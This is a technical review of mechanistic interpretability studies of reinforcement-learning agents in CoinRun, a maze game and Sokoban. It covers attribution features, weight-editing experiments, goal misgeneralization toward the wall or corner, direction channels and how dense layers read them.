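Layer 2b gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 samples per image, one for each grid position, while a dense layer gives one. The extra samples help less than their number suggests, because neighbouring positions see overlapping parts of the picture and more frames are easy to record. The researchers also used positions to name their directions. They found where each direction was strongest and cut out the patch of the image there. One set of patches showed buzzsaws, another showed coins, and others showed enemies moving left or characters moving right. This method is harder to replace in a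 dense layer than the extra samples are, because a dense unit has no position and researchers can only show the whole frame for it.

Even at layer 2b, some directions did not have a single clear meaning. One responded to "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin direction also responded to the square in the top left corner that encodes horizontal speed, when the agent was moving right at full speed. The researchers found this by looking for the strongest examples separately at each position. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so later layers can tell the two meanings apart by position. The first dense layer is well suited to this because it has separate weights for each position, but nobody has shown that it does so.

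The resulting interface displays the attributions in colour over a recording of play. The researchers used it to trace sudden changes in the value to particular objects. In one frame the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. In another it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network treated the crouching grey-blue agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect play.

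Attributions were also very concentrated. In one hand-picked frame, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total. But some attributions had the wrong sign. A buzzsaw, for example, seemed to raise the value estimate at one position and lower it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspected that correlations in the levels were the cause. If the value should rise by 2% when the coin and wall at the end of the level come into view together, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would fit the training levels but produce quite different attributions.

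### Testing the features by editing weights

Cammarata, a co-author, devised a test of whether the agent relied on these features. Let v be the direction for buzzsaws, a list of 32 channel weights. The matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes any activation vector's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If v were (1, 0), for example, P would turn (5, 3) into (0, 3). The researchers multiplied the next convolution's kernel by P, so later layers could no longer receive that direction. Since v was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

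They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited for left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

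After the buzzsaw edit, failures at buzzsaws rose from 37 levels to 1,276, while failures in every other category changed by at most four levels. The other edit was less selective, since failures at right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97. This may be because enemies can turn round, but the edit may also have removed some of the signal for right-moving enemies.

This is stronger evidence than the attributions alone, and it also applies to the policy. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the value, but the edits changed how the agent played, so the policy must depend on the same information.

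The edit still did not make the agent fully blind to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures, so the edit got only about 39% of the way to full blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network has no skip connections, so any remaining information about buzzsaws must also have passed through layer 2b, in directions that the interface had not labelled as buzzsaws.

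### The layers that stayed unreadable

Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to identify readable features in layers other than 2b. The earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones mixtures of combinations of objects. The later layers include two convolutions, so the difficulty began before the first dense layer.

Some of this concentration was deliberate. The researchers used few convolutional layers, and they thought this change did the most to collect the object features in a single layer. They also added dense layers to allow "more non-visual processing". If the design worked as intended, the dense layers are where the agent decides what to do about the objects, but they remain unexplained because the published interfaces cover only the convolutional layers.

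Gradient-based feature visualization might have helped, because it works on units that have no position. It starts from random noise and gradually changes the image to make a chosen unit as active as possible. It often produces recognisable patterns on networks that classify photographs, but on the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour everywhere beyond the first layer. The researchers tried shifting the image during optimisation, penalising extreme colours, choosing other objectives and retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites, but none of these made a noticeable difference. They think CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can recognise objects from a few pixels. Such shortcuts work on real frames but behave unpredictably on other images. Dense units receive their input through the same shortcuts, so the method would probably fail on them too.

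Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, had similar trouble with networks that had no hidden dense layers. These networks took two consecutive CoinRun frames and predicted the reward, which is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. They had five convolutions, averaged each final channel over all positions and computed the prediction as a weighted sum of the averages. Images that Filan optimised for high predicted reward contained blotches of pink that turned cyan in the next frame. The networks predicted a reward of about 700 on average for these images.

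Filan also trained linear probes to predict the distance between the agent and the coin in frames where the coin was visible. For one network, always guessing the average distance gave a squared error of 1.83. The probe's error was 1.64 on the second convolution, 0.86 on the third, 1.63 on the fourth and 1.82 on the fifth. The distance was easiest to read at the third of five convolutions, as objects were in Hilton's agent, and the last convolution held almost no linearly readable information about it. Dense layers can't explain that loss here, because the network had none before the output.

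The pattern could have other causes. Each probe received only the average of each channel, so it would have missed a distance that the network stored as an arrangement of positions. The prediction also depends only on whether the agent reaches the coin, so the later layers may have dropped the exact distance. Filan's control experiment supports this second explanation. He trained similar networks to estimate the average distance between dots of the same colour, and the probes for the individual distances generally improved from layer to layer. Late layers therefore seem able to keep a quantity readable by probes when the output depends on it.

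### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed a different reason for the unreadable layers. Their diversity hypothesis says that features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, should become readable if and only if the training examples vary enough at that level. If the examples vary too little, memorising them works as well as learning a general feature, and a memorised shortcut need not correspond to anything a person would name. The researchers did not mean the "if" strictly, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

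OpenAI's level generator for CoinRun can arrange platforms, obstacles and enemies in a practically unlimited number of ways, but the artwork is much more limited. *Network Randomization* (2019) counts 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 agents and 9 moving obstacles. The rules never change. Buzzsaws always kill, the buttons always do the same things, and the coin is always at the end. On this account, layer 2b is readable because it processes the positions of objects, which vary widely, while the early layers process a small stock of artwork and the late layers a fixed set of rules.

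To test the idea, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent on whether they responded consistently to the same objects and whether their attributions made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents, and for the judgements also over the two researchers:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four judgements |
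|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so poor play does not explain why some had unreadable features. An agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly as it played, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

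The trend is large, but the judgements behind it were rough. For one agent with 100 training levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers did not see the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value curve was. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

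The evidence has a bigger gap for the dense layers. The experiment varied the number of layouts, so it supports the hypothesis at the level of objects, but it didn't vary the rules to test whether late layers became more readable. The researchers tried adding variety at the lowest level with randomly generated sprites, but this didn't improve feature visualization. They suggested that variety may matter only when the task forces the network to deal with it, because an agent can still find shortcuts through varied artwork. That makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, since one can always explain a failure by saying that the added variety didn't matter to the task.

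A direct test would be to train the same network on versions of CoinRun with different rules. Gravity could vary, or buzzsaws could be harmless in some levels. The agent has no memory, so the picture would need a mark showing which rules apply. If the later layers became readable while remaining dense, the fixed rules would have been a large part of what made them hard to read.

Later evidence on the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Two of its original proponents, Carter and Olah, worked with Henighan and colleagues on *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), a study of memorization in very small networks. They trained the networks to compress 10,000 rarely active features into a few numbers, often just two, and to reconstruct them. With few training examples, the networks gave each example its own direction, and the features looked scattered. With many examples, the networks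 stored five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. In a follow-up published alongside the study, Adam Jermyn found that this change came once each feature had appeared about ten times.

This gives a concrete mechanism for the "only if" half of the hypothesis, in which a network with too little data stores examples instead of features. But these networks don't take actions or process images, and they don't have separate levels of abstraction. They also did worst on new data at intermediate amounts of training data, whereas the CoinRun agents completed more unseen levels with each increase in training data. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), the one later study of CoinRun attribution maps covered here, used only 10 levels throughout.

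### Moving the coin

Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a wall, so an agent can succeed by learning to reach either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

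An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and that the small difference could come from better survival. Small changes to the training levels made agents pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of each level.

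The value estimate had also gone wrong, but in a different way from the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the value across 950 images, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then let the agent walk through the end wall. The value was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent got that far, the policy moved it through the wall and further right, away from the highest-value position.

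These results seem to conflict with the interface built on layer 2b, which had shown coins contributing positively to the value. The researchers also ran Hilton's published agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too, so a difference in the agents' behaviour does not explain the conflict. When they applied Hilton's attribution method to that agent on the modified levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The factorization also no longer produced a single direction for coins alone. Several directions responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground.

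Hilton commented that the comparison changed more than the coin's position, because the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the later Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show speed. The researchers had also used the modified levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions, so a coin direction might still receive some attribution there, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the modified ones. The example images could also mislead. They show only the strongest responses, so coins may appear in most of them even if a direction gives coins little weight.

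Each attribution at layer 2b is an activation times an average sensitivity. The coin's attribution can therefore fall because the layers up to 2b respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the layers above give the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

If the response at 2b stays the same, the later layers must be treating the coin differently depending on what surrounds it, as the function ReLU(coin + wall − 1) does, which gives the coin half the credit in ordinary frames and none when the wall is missing. The change could arise in the last two convolutions or in the dense layers. To find out which, one could record the coin channel's activation at 2b for coins in both places and follow the difference upwards layer by layer. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda lists as an open problem whether techniques like Hilton's could have predicted the misgeneralization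 in advance. Attributions on ordinary frames would not have been enough, since they can be identical for an agent that values coins anywhere and one that values them only beside a wall.

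## The maze agent: direction channels and the dense layers that read them

The CoinRun experiments do not show whether the agent's preference for the wall over the coin arises in the convolutions or in the dense layers. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents that make a similar mistake in a maze game, and other researchers have since traced the computation in one of these agents almost as far as its dense layers. In the last grid before flattening, single channels indicate which way the agent should move next. The dense layers may therefore do little more than weigh these signals against each other, though the evidence for this comes from the channels and the agent's behaviour rather than from the dense weights.

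### An agent trained with cheese in one corner

The agent steers a mouse through a randomly generated maze towards a piece of cheese. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random place inside a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere.

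*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes 15 of these networks, with regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. Each was trained with PPO on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. Most later work uses the 5 × 5 network, which sometimes heads for the corner instead of the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the corner region and the mouse had to choose between the paths to the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and less often when the cheese was far from the corner.

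The agent uses an IMPALA network with four times the usual number of channels. Its 15 convolutions end in 128 channels of 8 × 8 numbers, flattened into a list of 8,192. One hidden dense layer follows, then the two heads. Mini and colleagues give a total of 3.5 million parameters, which fits a dense layer of 256 units. That size would give the network 3.65 million parameters, compared with 2.60 million for 128 units and 5.75 million for 512. It is also the size used in duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala*, a public version of the design. The dense layer would then hold 57% of the parameters, a smaller share than in the standard IMPALA network, because quadrupling the channels multiplies the dense layer's weights by 4 but those of most convolutions by 16.

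Many of the 256 units may be dormant, meaning their output stays near zero. Trumpp and colleagues found that in IMPALA agents trained with PPO on Procgen, dormant units were especially common in the dense layer after flattening. They did not examine this agent, but anyone interpreting its weights should check for dormant units first.

### Cheese location halfway through the network

Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network, after the eighth convolution, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. They watched the channels while moving the cheese and found eleven whose positive activations followed it.

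They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a second maze and checking the most probable action at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but the 11% indicates that they also carry other information.

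A comparison with eleven randomly chosen channels was less striking. Averaged over all the free squares of 30 mazes, the change in action probabilities for the cheese channels was 1.26% when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese at a random location and 0.88% when the location matched. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, only the cheese channels responded to the cheese's location, but the effect looks small. This is probably partly because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way forward, so the average hides changes at the few squares where the mouse has to choose.

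Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often drew the mouse towards the matching place in the maze. Putting real cheese there worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

The path to the cheese may begin by leading away from it, so the cheese's location alone does not determine the next move. Seven more convolutions and the dense layers have to combine that location with the layout of the walls. In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

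### Finding channel 121

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a project from the ARENA training programme published in July 2023, started at the other end of the convolutions, with the last grid before flattening. It compared the network's activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other, so any part of the network with the same activations in both could not be carrying that difference. In the last grid, channel 121 differed the most.

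The channel's 64 activations cannot be negative after the ReLU. With both mazes rotated into four orientations, the activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two cases where the path to the cheese led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

Adding up the activations ignores where in the grid they occur. The author also looked at their positions and found only that high values appeared around the mouse, so the channel seems to give a direction for the mouse's current position rather than a map of the maze. This fits the finding by Trumpp and colleagues that Procgen agents play well when the network averages each channel instead of flattening it. An average is the sum divided by 64, so a dense layer that received only averages could still read a signal like this one. Flattening gives this agent's dense layer a separate weight for each of the 64 positions, which it may not need to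 read this signal.

Other channels in the same grid also indicated directions. Of the ten with the largest differences, 121 and 71 indicated up, 73 right, 112 left, and 123 and 17 down. Channel 80 mostly indicated left. Channel 21 was high for down or left, 35 for up or left, and 7 for up or right. The author checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other labels are based on the one pair of mazes and its rotations.

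A dense layer can distinguish between directions even when some channels contribute to more than one. Suppose that channel 21 adds equally to the scores for down and left, channel 123 adds only to down, and channel 112 adds only to left. If 21 and 123 are both at 30 and 112 is at 0, down scores 60 and left scores 30. If 112 is at 30 and 123 is at 0 instead, the scores are reversed. A weighted sum is enough to resolve the ambiguity, and each channel can still have a fixed effect on the outputs. Like the maze agent, a Sokoban agent has channels for the next action before its dense layers.

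### When the signal is wrong about the cheese

The author then looked at what the mouse did when channel 121 was high. The test used 25 × 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square and the channel's sum above 30. There were 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the familiar 5 × 5 region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of mazes in each group, counting the mouse's most probable move:

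| Cheese location | Direction of mouse | Path to cheese is up | Path to corner is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 5 × 5 region | Up | 99.5 | 0.2 |
| In the 5 × 5 region | Not up | 0 | 0.3 |
| Elsewhere | Up | 34.7 | 60.4 |
| Elsewhere | Not up | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The mouse went up in 99.7% of the mazes with cheese in the familiar region and in 95.1% of the others. But the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of the first group and only 39.1% of the second. In the second group, the channel's activity still usually matched the mouse's action, but it matched the path to the cheese much less often. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern for moves to the right. The mouse went right in 98% of mazes in both groups, while the cheese was in that direction in 98% of the first group and 33% of the second.

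The author warns that the contrast is probably exaggerated. Decision squares in the familiar mazes tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner, and the test did not control for this.

In all of these mazes, moving up led to either the cheese or the corner, so a high signal that did not point towards the cheese pointed towards the corner. The channel seems to indicate the next step towards a destination, which is sometimes the cheese and sometimes the corner. If so, at least part of the goal misgeneralization happens before the dense layers. A dense layer that only followed the signal would send the mouse to the corner when the signal pointed there, even if nothing in the layer itself favored the corner.

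The exceptions suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The mouse went another way in 11% of cases when up led to the cheese (4.4 of 39.1), but in less than 1% when up led to the corner (0.5 of 60.9). Channel 121 was above 30 in both situations, so something else probably also favoured the corner. Other direction channels could be responsible, or the dense weights could favour moves towards the corner. The difference could also arise if the signal was usually weaker when it pointed to the cheese, since the test required only that it exceed 30.

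### Removing the signal

The results for channel 121 so far are correlations. To test whether the channel affects behaviour, the author set it to zero throughout play in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up in these mazes, so an "up" signal should do more harm than good. The mazes were 15 × 15 because the agent almost never succeeded in larger ones with the cheese there.

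The edited agent found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% for the original. In 15.7% of mazes only the edited agent succeeded, and in 3.5% only the original did. (The four published outcomes add up to 98%, but the missing 2% is too small to close the gap.) Zero is a normal value for this channel, so the edit probably did not make the later layers fail by giving them an unusual input. The author considered the same test much less informative for channel 7, which never falls to zero in normal play.

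The experiment makes the author's conclusion likely, that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up, but it measured how often the mouse found the cheese, not how often it went up. Removing any channel that attracts the mouse to the top right might give the same improvement, whatever direction the channel stands for. A more specific test would be to change channel 121 at one decision square and measure the probabilities of all the moves. Another would be to remove channel 73, the "right" channel, in the same mazes. If the labels are correct, the mouse should then find the cheese less often.

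### Whether the dense layers add up the signals

Based on these results, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes that separate components across the network respond to different things in the maze, and that each pushes for a particular action. Under this hypothesis, the last layers combine the pushes, and the mouse goes to the cheese if the total push towards it is stronger than the total push towards the corner.

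Another experiment fits the hypothesis that many components contribute. Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes changed the action probabilities a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The remaining 112 channels must therefore carry enough information to choose a path. However, the experiment used only one maze, and some of the 16 channels never reach zero in normal play.

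The step from "the dense layers use these signals" to "the dense layers add them up" is much less certain. Suppose there are only two signals, one for up and one for right. One possible network adds each signal directly to the score for its direction. Another counts each signal only up to 10, which a dense layer can do by subtracting ReLU(signal − 10) from the signal. The last two columns show by how much the score for up exceeds the score for right:

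| Up signal | Right signal | Simple addition | Each signal capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 33 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 35 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Both networks go up when the up signal is high and the right signal is low, and both stop going up when the up signal is set to zero. They differ in the last row, where both signals are strong. The published tests select mazes by one channel at a time and do not report the strength of the others, so they cannot distinguish these two networks. A useful test would raise channel 121 gradually from zero to its usual maximum while holding everything else in the frame fixed. If the score for up minus the score for right followed a straight line, that would support simple addition over that range, while a bend would show that the dense units were switching on or off.

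A result from Trim and Grayston, who studied the same agent, counts against the simpler explanation that the policy head has a constant bias towards going up. They gave the agent a maze where the mouse could go either up or left, and left was the better route towards the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%. The policy head could still have a fixed preference for up, but it would have to be weak enough for the direction signals to overcome.

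### What the weights could show

The weights between channel 121 and the "up" output could test the hypothesis directly. The channel has 64 positions, so it has 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights into the dense layer, and each dense unit has one weight to the output. In a given frame, the effect on the output of raising the channel by 1 at position p is

k(p) = Σ uⱼ · wⱼ(p), summed over the dense units j that are on

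where wⱼ(p) is the weight from position p to unit j, and uⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. The 64 values of k form an 8 × 8 grid. Multiplying each one by the channel's activation at that position and adding the products gives the channel's exact contribution to the output in that frame.

If k is the same at every position, the channel contributes k times its sum, which is the quantity the author measured. With a hypothetical k of 0.1, raising the sum from 2 to 36 would raise the logit by 3.4 and make "up" about 30 times as likely relative to any output whose logit stayed the same. One would also have to compute the grids for the other outputs, because a channel that raised all the logits equally would not affect the choice.

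The policy head has 15 outputs for five actions because, as Turner and colleagues explain, Langosco's group used the same network design for every game. Two of the directions have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs correspond to taking no action. The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs, so a move with three moderately high logits can be more likely than a move with one slightly higher logit.

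The grid might also be uneven. Each of its positions covers an area about three squares wide in a full-size maze. Because channel 121 is active only around the mouse, k(p) measures how much an "up" signal counts when the mouse is in that area. If "up" counted for more on the right side of the maze, below the corner, the dense layer would add its own preference for the corner to the one already in the channels. The author's suggestion that the misgeneralization may be confined to specific channels would then be only partly true.

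Uneven training could also have made the weights uneven. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always near the top right, so a mouse that had learned the game would seldom visit the bottom right. The weights for that area would have had less useful training than those along the usual routes. This might help explain why the agent does so badly with cheese there, but it is a guess that could be checked against the grids.

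A researcher would need to repeat the calculation over many frames, since k changes whenever a dense unit switches on or off. (Oozeer's bilinear maze agent has no ReLUs in its dense layer, so its weights can be decomposed exactly.) If the grid stayed nearly the same across frames, the dense layer would be close to simple addition. If the grid depended on which other channels were active, the layer would be applying conditions, such as following "up" only when "right" is weak. The researcher could also rank all 128 channels by their effect on each move and check whether the ten from the paired mazes rank highest.

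The study of channel 121 did not examine these weights. They would not have explained why the channel responds to the path to the corner, because that depends on the convolutions before it. The author guesses that the network learned to go to the corner early in training and then shifted towards the cheese, but that training ended before the older goal had disappeared.

### Colouring the layers

Trim and Grayston tried to interpret whole layers of this agent instead of looking for channels with a particular function. Their method treats each position in a layer's grid as a point with one coordinate per channel. A clustering algorithm groups positions with similar activations, and the researcher colours each position by its group to produce an image. They applied the method to three convolutional layers but not to the dense layers that follow.

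In the first convolution, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. Each type of corner had four subgroups, perhaps because a 3 × 3 kernel can overlap a corner in four positions. The researchers described the groups in the second convolution as fuzzy and did not claim to understand them. The region associated with the mouse had spread along the nearby corridors, with different groups in different directions, and they thought this might be the start of a search for a path.

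In the third layer, where Mini and colleagues had found the cheese channels, one clustering algorithm put a large part of the grid into a single group and every other position into a group of its own. Another algorithm and grouping by hand gave images that the researchers could not explain. They suggested that the layer might represent more abstract things or might have discarded details such as short dead ends.

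The method is part of the reason the network seems to become less readable with depth in these results. Eleven channels in the third layer track the cheese clearly enough for a person to see, but they make up only a small part of the 128 coordinates that determine the groups. Channel 121 is in a much later layer and has one of the simplest interpretations in the network. The author found it by checking which activations changed when the correct move changed, and the same test can be applied just as easily to a dense unit.

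The colouring method would need a change to work on the dense layer, which provides only one point per frame instead of hundreds or thousands. One could run the network with the mouse on each free square in turn, as Mini and colleagues did to draw the agent's preferred move at every square, and record the 256 dense activations each time. A full-size maze has 337 free squares, which would give 337 points to group and colour on a map of the maze. If the dense layer mainly adds up direction signals, the colours should largely follow the next move. Squares with the same next move might still get different colours, because the value head uses the same activations and its estimate depends on the distance to the cheese.

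## Sokoban: the next action is present before the dense layers

In the maze agent, single channels indicated a direction, but nobody traced what the dense layers did with them. Researchers have traced more of how an agent chooses its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined every channel in the agent's convolutional layers and found that four of the channels entering the dense layers already contain the next move.

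Each Sokoban level here is a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, leaving an 8 × 8 playable area. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each move, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

### A recurrent network with a dense head

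The agent uses the DRC(3,3) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three main layers are ConvLSTMs, convolutional layers with a memory that carries over from one run to the next. The network runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick, and the third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick.

Each layer has 32 channels, and the grids never shrink, so every position in a channel corresponds to one square of the level, though some channels are offset by a square or two. After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's output into 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers. These feed a dense layer of 256 units with a ReLU, followed by separate policy and value heads (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). The dense layer and heads hold 820,741 of the network's 1,285,125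 parameters, or 64%. The agent trained for 2 billion steps with IMPALA, the algorithm the IMPALA network is named after, rather than with PPO.

### From a plan to a move

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels, which hold the agent's planned moves. If a "box down" channel is active at a square, the agent is going to push a box down from that square. A whole plan appears as a trail of active squares. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it.

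The network turns this plan into a move in three stages. It first converts box moves into agent moves. To push a box down, the agent has to stand one square above it, so an "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel, shifted up one square. The agent channels also extend their own paths from the agent to the boxes.

To get the agent's next move, the network then picks out the move planned for the agent's square. Four grid-next-action channels do this, one for each direction. A signal marking the agent's position raises all four at that square, while the agent channel for each direction lowers the three grid-next-action channels for the other directions. By the second tick, only the channel for the planned direction is strongly active there.

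In the last stage, the network spreads this signal over the whole grid. A built-in pooling step takes the maximum and mean of each channel over all squares and passes a weighted combination of the two to every square at the next tick. If a channel is 0.8 on one square and 0 on the other 99, its maximum is 0.8 and its mean is 0.008, so the maximum carries nearly all of the signal. At the third tick, one of four pooled-next-action channels is active across the whole board, where the dense layer reads it.

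One of these pooled channels marks the agent's position at the first tick and stands for "left" at the third. A researcher who looked at all the ticks together would call it polysemantic, but the dense layer receives only the third tick.

The network rebuilds the next-action channels on every move. The researchers tested this by replacing some channels' memory with what the network would compute from the previous frame alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, but by only 10.5% when they did it to the other 37, which include all eight next-action channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

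### What pooling saves the dense layer

Without the last two stages, the dense layer would have to find the agent and look up the plan at that square. The table compares what it would need to do to recognise "down" from each kind of channel:

| Input | Computation for "down" |
|---|---|
| Agent channels and the agent's position | Check each of the 64 squares for both the agent and a planned "down" |
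| Grid-next-action channels | Add up the "down" channel over all squares |
| Pooled-next-action channels | Read the "down" channel at any one square |

The first task requires combining two signals at every square. A simple solution would use one ReLU unit for each combination of square and direction, or 64 × 4 = 256 units, the entire layer. With the grid channels, one weighted sum per direction is enough, but the layer still needs a suitable weight at every square where the agent might stand. Training can adjust each weight only when the agent is on that square. (Channel 121 in the maze agent, which is active around the mouse, would give its dense layer a similar task.) With the pooled channels, the agent's position no longer matters, and every frame helps train all the weights.

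Pooling also affects how to read the dense weights. If a pooled channel has the same activation s at every square, a dense unit receives s times the sum of its 100 weights for that channel. Those weights could look random and still have the same effect as 100 equal weights with the same sum. Four sums per unit, one for each pooled channel, would then describe the effect of 400 weights. This is only approximate, because the real channels are not perfectly uniform. Taufeeque and colleagues did not examine the dense weights, so nobody has checked how simple these sums are.

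The network also resolves most conflicts between directions before the dense layers. The kernels connecting the path channels strengthen each direction and subtract it from the others at the same square. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active. The dense layers here mostly receive a single direction, while those in the maze agent may still have to compare competing directions.

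### Overwriting the next action

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 10,000 moves and edited the channels to make the agent do something other than what it was about to do:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The agent-movement channels score low partly because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. The network also has time to undo an edit to the plan. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped forcing a poor one, and that it resisted pushes that would obviously trap a box. By contrast, only the dense layers come after an edit to the pooled channels at the third tick.

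The 99.7% may overstate how precisely the edits control the agent. In the main text, an edit succeeds if the agent takes any alternative target action, but an appendix describes steering it to a random action. If the researchers tried all three alternatives and needed only one to work, three independent edits that each worked 86% of the time would give 99.7%. How success was counted made a large difference in the 2024 experiments, where edits based on a probe for box directions succeeded 49.3% of the time on average and 82.5% of the time when any of the three directions counted.

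Even a perfect score would show only that the pooled channels are sufficient to set the action. The paper makes a stronger claim, that the pooled and grid channels are "completely responsible" for predicting the action. But the dense layer also receives the other 24 channels of the last layer, which include target locations and parts of the plan, and a large enough edit to the pooled channels could outweigh any contribution from these. One could test the stronger claim by leaving the eight next-action channels unchanged and copying the other 24 from a different level. If those 24 channels don't affect the choice of move, the action probabilities should stay the same.

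### Replacing the dense head with 135 numbers

The 2024 paper had already found the four pooled channels but did not explain how the network produced them. The convolutional layers can run on a grid of any size, but the dense layer accepts only 10 × 10 grids, so the paper used the four channels to get around this limit.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the dense head with one linear probe per direction, applied with the same weights at every square of the last layer. They combined each probe's outputs across the grid using the mean, the maximum and the share of positive squares. This replacement has 135 parameters instead of about 820,000, and it chose the same action as the dense head 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The fitted weights were 1.21 for the mean and −0.06 for the maximum, as expected when the signal covers the whole grid.

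With the new head, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, including one that was 13 × 17. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those it had trained on. A very simple function of the last layer is therefore enough to play the game, though the agent failed most of the levels.

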